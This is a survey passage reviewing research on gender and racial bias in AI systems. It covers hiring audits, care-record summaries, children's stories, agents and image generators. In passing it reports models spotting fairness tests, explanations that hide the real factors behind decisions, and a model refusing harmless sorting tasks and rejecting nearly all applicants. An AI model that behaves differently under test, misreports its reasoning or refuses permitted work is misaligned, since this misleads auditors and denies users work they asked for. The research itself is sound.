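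Compression, the internal measure, explained more than half of the differences in bias between models when measured on the biographies (r² = 0.567), but almost none when measured on WinoBias sentences (r² = 0.025). The models and the definition of bias were the same in both cases. The models came from only four ways of preparing the training data, so a few clusters of similar models may account for much of the first correlation. Still, a researcher who had used only WinoBias would have concluded that the internal measure did not predict bias.

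The make-up of the test data can reverse a result. More than 90% of the nurses in the biographies were women, and other occupations were also unbalanced. Orgad and Belinkov tested one model on the original biographies and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. They measured precision, the share of the model's guesses of an occupation that were correct. Women's advantage in precision tended to be larger in occupations with more women when the model was tested on the original data (a correlation of 0.71), but smaller in those occupations when it was tested on the balanced versions (−0.80 and −0.89).

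For example, suppose a model recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses. Of the 10,000 women and 10,000 men in other jobs, it mistakes 2% of the women and 1% of the men for nurses.

| Nurses in the test | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| 900 women, 100 men | 810 of 1,010 (80%) | 80 of 180 (44%) |
| 500 women, 500 men | 450 of 650 (69%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

The model behaves the same way in both rows. In the first row, precision for men is low because there are so few male nurses that the 100 false alarms outnumber the 80 correct guesses. Balancing the test removes this effect and shows that the model is more likely to call a woman a nurse.

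Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced data for measuring bias in a model. This makes sense for comparing models, but a recruitment agency whose nurses are mostly women would see results closer to those in the first row. To predict the agency's results, a developer needs data that resemble its applicants.

### Choosing a model to write with

Lum and colleagues compared bias tests with tasks that people give to chatbots. They asked seven models to write bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers, and short paragraphs for people learning English. The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Each model wrote about 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women, and the researchers counted pronouns to decide whether a text was about a man or a woman.

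They scored the texts in three ways. If m and f are the shares of texts about men and women for one occupation, and s and a are the shares that match and contradict the stereotype, the scores are

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

where each average is over the 40 occupations. Zero is the unbiased result in every case, but the scores can disagree completely, as two imaginary models show.

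| Imaginary model | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stereotype for every job | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Writes about women 75% of the time for every job | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each score had a matching bias test. For the stereotype score, models had to identify who "he" or "she" referred to in WinoBias sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." For the other two, the researchers gave models a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared how likely male and female words were to come next.

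On all three tests, the middle-sized Llama 2 model, with 13 billion parameters, was the least biased of its family, so a developer would naturally have chosen it for writing. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of score and writing task, which were neutrality in the English lessons and skew in the bedtime stories. Picking one of the three models at random would have been right three times on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

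Nine overlapping comparisons among three models make it unlikely that the tests usually identify the best model, which is what a developer would want to use them for. The comparisons are too limited to show that the tests are worthless. The models are also old, and the study covered only gender and occupation.

Results on one writing task did not predict results on another well either, and this may be the more important result. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write skewed customer profiles. A realistic test therefore improves on an artificial one mainly for the use it imitates. Lum and colleagues conclude that developers need to evaluate each use separately, which is expensive for a general chatbot with thousands of uses. Even their own prompts were guesses, because companies publish little data on what users type.

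### Why direct questions can miss bias

Test results may also differ from behavior in use because developers have trained models to respond well to obvious questions about prejudice. Earlier research cited by Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Bai and colleagues tried less direct questions, adapted from research on people.

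In their word association test, a model receives a list of words and has to write one of two group labels next to each. In one case, GPT-4 had to choose "girl" or "boy" for 14 school subjects. It wrote "girl" next to five of the seven humanities subjects and "boy" next to five of the seven sciences. The score is

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

on a scale where 1 is a complete match with the stereotype, 0 is no association and −1 is a complete reversal. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias in 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

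A second test measured bias in the models' decisions. A model first wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, who were running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then suggested who should lead which. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the eight models, the decisions disadvantaged marginalised groups more often than expected by chance, although the bias was less consistent than in the word associations.

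Results on the two tests were related. In GPT-4, the odds of a biased decision were 2.68 times as high with the maximum word association as with none, so a 50% chance of a biased decision with no association would rise to 73% at the maximum. This link is stronger than most earlier studies had found, but Bai and colleagues designed the decisions to mirror the word lists, which they acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic. They also put both tests in the same prompt, so the link may partly come from GPT-4 matching its decisions to the word associations it had just written.

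*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in ten models. Stronger associations on a test of this kind predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

The way a question frames the choice also affects how much bias a test finds. GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time than when it had to choose between two. It said yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time for the humanities. A forced choice between two people reveals preferences too weak to change a yes-or-no answer. Neither result is the model's "real" level of bias, and which is more relevant depends on the use. The forced choice is more relevant to an employer who ranks applicants against each other, and the single question to one who checks each applicant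 against fixed requirements.

Models can show less bias when asked about a group directly than when dialect only implies the group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical criminal cases were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' descriptions were much more positive. Training on human feedback had improved the direct answers but not the judgements based on dialect.

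Users seldom state their race, but many write in a dialect. A test that names groups explicitly, as most BBQ items do, would miss bias triggered by dialect. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Small changes in wording

Indirect tests are just as sensitive to wording as direct ones. The models in Bai and colleagues' study strongly associated the word "black" with negative words, but the association was weaker for names of African origin, even though both versions are supposed to measure attitudes to much the same people. One possible reason is that "black" also has negative uses unrelated to race, as in "a black mood".

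Orgad and Belinkov describe earlier research in which different sentence templates for the same bias gave weakly correlated results. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that small changes to a prompt can alter the gender bias that researchers measure in language models, and sometimes reverse its direction. Models answered differently when the prompt made it more obvious that the subject was gender bias. They also tended to show more bias when asked to choose an answer than in the probabilities they gave to each option.

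A test score therefore measures a model's response to particular wording. Averaging over many phrasings makes the score more stable, but it could still miss how the model responds to the one phrasing a company builds into its product.

### Whether the model reasons first

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and doing so can change a bias score more than switching models would. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave Bai and colleagues' word association test to models from four companies, with and without this reasoning. They ran it 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes.

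| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude had the highest score of the four without reasoning and one of the two lowest with it. Of the two large reductions, Claude's is the cleaner result because it came from a single model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning turned on or off. For GPT, the researchers had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

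Llama had no such setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step, which made no difference. Jia and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce bias in the ten models they tested. Reasoning may help only in models trained to use it in a certain way, but there isn't enough evidence yet to tell.

Apsel and Jones expected reasoning to weaken learned associations in general. They tested this with words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but often appears near words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations. Among the stereotypes, it weakened the link between race and guilt the most, and had the least effect on words about skin tone, such as "dark" and "light", which have many other meanings. This suggests that reasoning may help some models identify a familiar stereotype and avoid it. If so, it would help least with associations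 that a model does not identify as sensitive, and a developer who tested only famous stereotypes would overestimate the benefit.

A test result may also not apply to a product that runs with settings different from those tested. If a company turned reasoning off to save time and money, for example, scores measured with reasoning on would no longer describe its product.

### Does longer reasoning show prejudice?

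In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) studied how much reasoning a model does rather than what it answers. They borrowed the idea from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words or pictures by pressing one of two keys. Most people are slower when, for example, Black faces share a key with pleasant words than when White faces do. Psychologists have traditionally interpreted this delay as a sign of an automatic association.

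Lee and Lai counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces before its answer, because models have no key presses to time. They told a model to treat men as related to career and women as related to family, then asked it to categorise a name such as "Steve". In other trials they reversed the instruction. They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 versions of the wording.

Four of the models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used more tokens in most of the tests when the instruction went against the stereotype. For o3-mini the average difference was 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype in the tests about race and gender.

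*When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) compares the models' longer reasoning with the way people take longer over things that come to mind less easily. On this view, reasoning length can reveal associations that do not show in an inoffensive final answer. The experiment supports the existence of these associations, because the two instructions were equally simple and differed only in how well they fit the stereotype.

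But an association is not the same as prejudice. All five models also used more tokens when told to link flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, a test that involves no social group. The models may use more tokens for any instruction that conflicts with common usage. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models tend to form a quick first guess and then write much more text when their later reasoning disagrees with it. A model whose first guess for "Steve" is "career" would use more tokens to answer "family", even if it followed the instruction perfectly.

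Claude's results make the token count even harder to interpret. A model could reason longer because an instruction conflicts with its associations or because it is considering whether the instruction is offensive. Claude discussed whether the task was related to bias in 88% of its reasoning texts, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. It also refused 21% of the requests, mostly those that matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai think its safety training probably explains the reversal.

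The details don't quite fit that explanation. Claude mentioned the IAT by name 1,231 times when the instruction went against the stereotype and 441 times when it matched, yet it used more tokens when the instruction matched. Refusals tended to be long, but Lee and Lai had excluded them from the main comparison. They found that the content of the reasoning did not readily explain the differences in its length.

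Other researchers doubt that a model's reasoning text reveals much about how it reaches its answer. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, argues that calling this text "thinking" is misleading and leads to questionable research. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill says there is "no guarantee" that the text is meaningful. This objection is stronger against interpreting what the text says than against measuring its length, because a consistent difference in length still needs an explanation.

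The Implicit Association Test (IAT) used on people is also disputed. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports that an analysis of 109,000 IAT sessions suggests scores depend more on people's effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. If caution partly explains the delay in people, a delay in a model is not clear evidence of prejudice either.

Lee and Lai's experiment also couldn't harm anyone. The models were told how to sort names, and a model that reasoned for longer could still sort them as instructed. To connect reasoning length with unfair treatment, researchers would have to measure it while a model ranks real applications or answers patients' questions, then check whether people had worse outcomes when the model reasoned for longer.

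## What biases appear when language models are given practical tasks?

Language models show different biases in different tasks, sometimes in opposite directions. In recent hiring tests, most models treated Black and White applicants alike or slightly favoured Black applicants, and many favoured women. In stories about talking animals, models almost never made the main character female. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers gave models realistic material but no employer or care worker acted on the output, so it doesn't show how often models have harmed anyone.

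### Choosing whom to interview

Economists have long used paired audits to test employers for discrimination. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method to test 14 language models. They invented pairs of applicants for 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model received one applicant at a time and could only answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

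GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. The gap was similar, at 1.6 points, in an earlier field experiment on 108 large US companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women. The table shows four of the models.

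| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points for White names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

These gaps understate how often a name changed the decision. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 of them and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12%. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or about 15%, but most of these differences went in opposite directions and cancelled out. A model can therefore treat two groups almost equally on average and still make many arbitrary decisions about individuals.

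GPT-3.5-turbo's preference matches a bias among employers, which probably also appears in the text they and others have put on the web. The later models' preferences are harder to trace to web data. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality, and that improved post-training then moved them back towards it. This is plausible, but they tested only finished models, and their comparison includes only one earlier model. Models from the same year and developer also differed. Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear racial gap, unlike the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, released four months earlier.

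The preference for women also appears outside English. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. On a scale of 1 to 10, résumés with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher, although the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed the names. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so the models were not simply reproducing who holds such jobs.

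### Searching résumés and estimating pay

An employer with thousands of applications may use a search tool to pick out the résumés that a person or a chatbot then reads. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated this step. They used embedding models that represent whole documents instead of single words. A search tool can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description, often with the formula

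similarity(r, j) = (r · j) / (|r| × |j|)

where r stands for the résumé's numbers and j for the job's. The result is highest when the two lists point in the same direction.

The search tools favoured White-associated names. A later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports that Black men in particular were at a disadvantage. This and the finding that recent chatbots slightly favour Black applicants can both be true, because the search tools are embedding models, which developers train to place related texts close together, not to answer questions about people. Changing how a chatbot answers may therefore leave the search tool unchanged. If an employer used the search tool to choose which applicants the chatbot assessed, a Black applicant ranked too low by the search tool would never reach the chatbot.

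Bias can also vary between a model's different outputs about the same person. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Each model did this twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The job lists barely differed, apart from slightly more management roles for men. The recommendations used warmer words for women and more assertive ones for men.

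Part of this difference came from the résumés themselves, because the researchers had added adjectives such as "empathetic" to the female versions and "decisive" to the male ones. So they also tested 300 résumés with the same adjectives in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The models may have been predicting what men and women tend to earn. If so, an employer who used the estimates to set pay would pass an existing pay gap on to new staff.

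### Adding realistic details

Details unrelated to race can bring out a racial gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple hiring tests in which an instruction not to discriminate had nearly eliminated bias. They kept that instruction and added details from real companies, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

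The effect of each detail depended on the others. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, and came back when the researchers added the 10% rule. For that last step they used an older Claude model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Removing the description's language about diversity, such as "people from all backgrounds", made little difference, although the researchers had suspected that it was responsible.

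An employer could not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

Removing names would not have been enough either, because some models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from a historically Black college even when the résumé had no name. A college can also suggest prestige or region, so Karvonen and Marks tested whether race was involved. Using a separate set of examples, they found the direction in each model's internal values that distinguished Black people from White people, then set every applicant to the midpoint along that direction. The gap mostly disappeared, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

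Their study is closer to real recruitment than most, but the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, so the gaps may come from how that instruction combined with the other details. Nobody has explained why a description of Meta has this effect, and no pattern in web text obviously predicts it.

### How much of the result comes from the test?

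*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examined how much an audit's design affects its result, using 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. To see whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rate an applicant from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applicants.

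None of the 36 comparisons between groups, all planned before data collection, was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. A gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's would have been obvious. Ratings slightly favoured Black applicants in four of the five models, by 0.047 points on average, so a very small bias remains possible.

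The order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking about as much as the group they belonged to. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between groups was 0.049 standard deviations, though the gap between these two effects could be due to chance. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a similar pattern with 210 résumés and four models. Names that suggested race, ethnicity or Indian caste had little or no effect, but swapping the order of two résumés significantly changed which one the models picked.

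Some tests are also easy for models to recognise. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same résumé under four names, the models always ranked the four equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal ranks are not evidence that the models lacked a preference or that they were hiding one. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of applicants with different qualifications, which the models described as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

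The study used only 12 profiles for each task and turned off the models' reasoning where possible. Names were the only sign of race, so the study could not have found the kind of bias that dialect triggered in earlier models.

Even the statistics can create an apparent bias. For *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests covering the same three tasks, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave each profile six names, one for each combination of two genders and three racial groups. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two identical requests. The first was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of bias. But six random numbers will usually be more spread out than two. For a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.534 standard deviations with six numbers and 1.128 with two,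 so the ratio without any bias is

2.534 / 1.128 = 2.25

Almost all of the apparent bias therefore came from an error in the comparison. After correcting the error and collecting more data, the researchers found a consistent difference between groups in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. All four were in hiring, and in each, White men scored lowest, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group.

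### How a cut-off changes the outcome

The effect of a small difference in scores depends on how many people an employer accepts. Suppose a model's scores for two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the second group's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower. If c is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the first group's average, then

share of first group accepted = 1 − Φ(c)

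share of second group accepted = 1 − Φ(c + 0.1)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table shows the result for four cut-offs.

| First group accepted | Second group accepted | Ratio | People lost per 10,000 in second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.92 | 398 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 | 164 |
| 5% | 4.1% | 0.81 | 95 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 | 24 |

The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because high scores quickly become rare, so slightly lowering a group's scores removes a larger share of the people above a high cut-off than above a low one. US guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a sign of possible discrimination (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*). The model in the table would pass this test at the first three cut-offs and fail at the fourth,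 although its scores don't change.

The strictest cut-off, 1%, has the worst ratio, but the second group loses the fewest places there. Most of the studies above report the gap in percentage points, and an auditor who did the same would find the 50% cut-off worst (4 points, compared with 0.24 at the 1% cut-off). The ratio also depends on the size of the original difference. With a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, about what Vohra and Ravikiran found in hiring ratings, the ratio at the 1% cut-off would be 0.90.

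Small samples can also push a ratio below four-fifths. In one of the *AgentFairBench* hiring tests, Claude Sonnet accepted 50.0% of applications from White men and 64.6% of those from Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The model judged each of 24 profiles twice, so these rates represent 24 and 31 acceptances out of 48. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, applied nine fairness measures to one résumé-matching system. Changes in scores and shortlists were acceptable for every group signal they tested, but two ranking measures gave borderline results, one of them for résumés with no group signal.

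None of these audits followed real applicants. To show that a model had harmed people, researchers would need records of whom an employer rejected and evidence that the model affected those decisions. Some applicants have alleged such harm in court, including against the software company Workday, but allegations alone don't establish it. Recruiters who review a model's recommendations won't necessarily correct its bias. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

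### Summarising care records

Many tasks, such as summarising, have no accepted or rejected applicants to count. Care workers in the United Kingdom and the United States use language models to summarise notes about the people they look after, and a summary can be accurate but still leave out something important. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for gender bias in such summaries using real records of 617 older people from one London local authority. Each record had a male and a female version that were otherwise the same. Several models summarised both versions, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, which were released in 2024.

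Gemma described men's needs more directly than women's. For example, it wrote that a man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but that the woman in the matching record had "subsequent health complications". It described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
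| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" appears more often in women's summaries because Gemma often began them with phrases such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while men's summaries more often went straight to the needs. Gemma rarely invented illnesses for the men. Rickman checked 54 medical terms across all the models' summaries and found only 18 cases where a summary mentioned a term that was not in the original record. The differences therefore came mostly from leaving out information about women.

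Gemma's summaries of care records were more positive about women than about men, which could lead to women getting less help. Negative sentences in a care record often describe needs, and councils provide care according to need. An automatic measure of tone could easily have made this difference look like a bias in women's favour.

Rickman did not observe any care decisions, so this harm is only a possibility. Staff also assess people in person, which should correct some misleading impressions. The study used records of at most 500 words, much shorter than a full case history, and the models it tested are now old.

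Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in tone, topics or individual words, although it worked from the same records as Gemma and was about the same size. Neither company has published its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference came from the data or from post-training. However, Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia content.

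### Writing children's stories

Lum and colleagues had already shown that a model's bias in one kind of story does not predict its bias in other writing tasks. Animal stories are a useful further case because an animal's gender is usually open and developers are less likely to have prepared their models for such stories. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop, and asked them to continue the story. They collected 23,800 stories about seven animals, including a bear, a cat and a mouse. About 1,300 people had completed almost the same task for an earlier study.

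| Main character | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| Female | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| Neither | 57.2% | 46.7% |

Finkley and colleagues argue that developers may have taught models to avoid gender to prevent bias, and so made female characters disappear. Avoiding gender explains only part of the result. Among characters with a gender, 25% were female in people's stories but only 5% in the models'. If the models had replaced "he" and "she" with "it" equally often, that share would have stayed at 25%. They must also have replaced "she" more often than "he", or have started with a smaller share of female characters. The people in the comparison were mostly readers of an online magazine, *The Pudding*, and may not be typical of authors or parents.

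The models also differed widely. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), 65% of GPT-5.1's characters were male, compared with 12% of Olmo 3's. Olmo 3 left 85% of its animals without a gender. In stories about people at work, however, post-training had led a model from the same family to write about more women.

Melanie Walsh, the senior author, told UW News that because most of the models are proprietary, "we can only poke at them from the outside". Olmo 3 is an exception, so researchers could give its earlier versions the same story openings to see when the female animals disappeared. The study did not do this or test how such stories affect children.

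### Stereotypes in ten languages

Researchers who count only gender will miss other stereotypes. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked for stereotypes without choosing them in advance. They asked 23 models for short stories in ten languages and specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion, age or income. Three language models then recorded the character's other traits. The researchers collected about 650,000 stories and measured each association with its lift:

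lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Here P(b) is the share of all characters who have trait b, and P(b | a) is the share of characters with trait a who also have trait b. For example, if 5% of all characters worked in finance but 12% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.4. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

Many of the associations were harmless, such as the link between being old and being retired. The researchers asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. More capable models did no better. Claude Opus answered 99.7% of the questions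 on BBQ correctly, but models of its generation still produced these patterns. Someone who reads a single story about a Jewish banker would have no reason to notice the pattern.

About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A link between poverty and disability appeared in all ten. A company that tested its product only in English could therefore miss many of the harmful associations that its users in other countries read. The researchers may also have missed some, because people in the UK judged the results for every language, including Hindi and Arabic.

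A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which came from ten developers. Le Jeune and colleagues think the models probably inherited them from similar training data and post-training. Web data are a likely source of an old stereotype like the one about Jewish people and money. But the researchers did not examine the training data, and some developers also train models on text written by other models, which could spread a stereotype from one model to another.

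### When models act for people

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. A biased assumption at one step could affect everything that follows, so agents might be more biased than chatbots. The *AgentFairBench* tests provide some early evidence. Morla and colleagues asked models to decide on an applicant directly, reason first, stage a debate between a supporter and a critic of the applicant, or say whether they needed more information. Bias did not steadily increase as the procedure became more elaborate. However, each procedure was a single request, and the models never used a tool or received the information they asked for, so the tests could not show how bias builds up over many steps. The researchers cite a credit-scoring simulation in which a group of agents produced a bias that could not be attributed to any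 one of them.

Other studies give an agent an identity and observe how it behaves. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), assigning agents a demographic identity irrelevant to the task reduced their performance by up to 26.2%.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the everyday choices GPT-5.4 makes when it plays different people. The model played 20 people from each of several groups, defined by race, gender or political views, and chose between two reasonable actions in each situation. The situations, such as ordering lunch or caring for a child with a fever, came from a US survey of how people spend their time. Choices differed between groups in 506 situations. Across 20 relevant situations, for instance, Native American and Pacific Islander characters used formal channels such as an online booking system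 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters.

The 506 cases do not show how common such differences are, because the researchers were searching for them. If a situation showed no clear difference, they could replace it up to three times. With four attempts and a 5% significance threshold, they would find a difference by chance up to 19% of the time even where none existed. They searched 804 combinations of activity and type of group, so chance could explain about 150 of the cases, but not most of them.

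GPT-5.4 was also playing members of these groups, not serving or judging them. The findings therefore matter most for researchers who use models to stand in for people in surveys and simulations, because stereotyped characters would give misleading results. They could also matter for personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which remember details about their users. An agent that guessed a user's background might book a cheaper flight with two stops because it assumed the user would not pay for a direct one. Alexander and colleagues did not test agents working for real users. Researchers could do so by giving the same errands to agents whose users differ only in the group their details suggest, then comparing what the agents buy, book and send.

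## Why do image generators show a stereotype in some prompts and not in others?

A picture of a person has to show a face, a body and usually clothes, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. An image generator fills in the missing details with whatever usually appeared with the prompt's words in its training data. If the prompt names a job, the job tends to determine the person's apparent gender, and changing the setting has little effect. If the prompt doesn't name a job, the person's apparent gender can depend on an activity, a place or a single adjective instead. A generator can therefore look fair on one set of prompts and stereotyped on another.

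### How a generator fills the gaps

Many generators start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, give a common rule for combining the two:

combined prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with prompt − w × prediction without prompt

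where w sets how much influence the prompt has. If w is 0, only the prediction with the prompt counts. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the two. If the prompt asks for a nurse, this pushes the picture towards whatever sets pictures of nurses apart from pictures in general. That includes scrubs, but it may also include being a woman. None of the audits below isolated this effect, so it is only a possible reason why generators exaggerate stereotypes.

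Smith and colleagues suspect that image compression also contributes to the bias. Many generators work on a compressed image and expand it at the end. The compression works best on details common in the training data, so it may lose some rarer skin tones and facial features.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, tested prompts that leave gender open. They took captions such as "a person playing an instrument", replaced "person" with "man" or "woman", and generated all three pictures from the same starting noise. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, the "person" pictures looked more like the "man" pictures than the "woman" pictures. The same difference already appeared in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers before the picture is generated. In the oldest version, the numbers for "person" and "man" prompts had a similarity of 0.931 (1 means identical),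 compared with 0.909 for "person" and "woman". The gap is small, but it was in the same direction in every model and every set of captions.

Objects mentioned in the prompt appeared about equally often for men and women, while other objects appeared at different rates. A prompt for "a guitar" should produce a guitar for anyone, but a prompt for "an instrument" may produce one kind for a man and another for a woman.

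### Early audits and today's defaults

Early audits mostly used prompts for one person at a time. According to Wan and Chang's *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024), Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that Stable Diffusion drew every flight attendant as a woman and most software developers and chefs as men. Also in 2023, Luccioni and colleagues found that adjectives, as well as job titles, could produce stereotyped faces. In another 2023 audit, cited by Smith and colleagues, only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of their US workforce figures. Results sometimes differed between generators. When prompted for a singer, one small model tended to draw men, while Stable Diffusion tended to draw women.

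In the audit *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, published in February, Balestrio (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that specified a photorealistic picture but gave no information about the person, not even a job. Each model produced 400 pictures per prompt, 3,200 in all, and software classified the faces.

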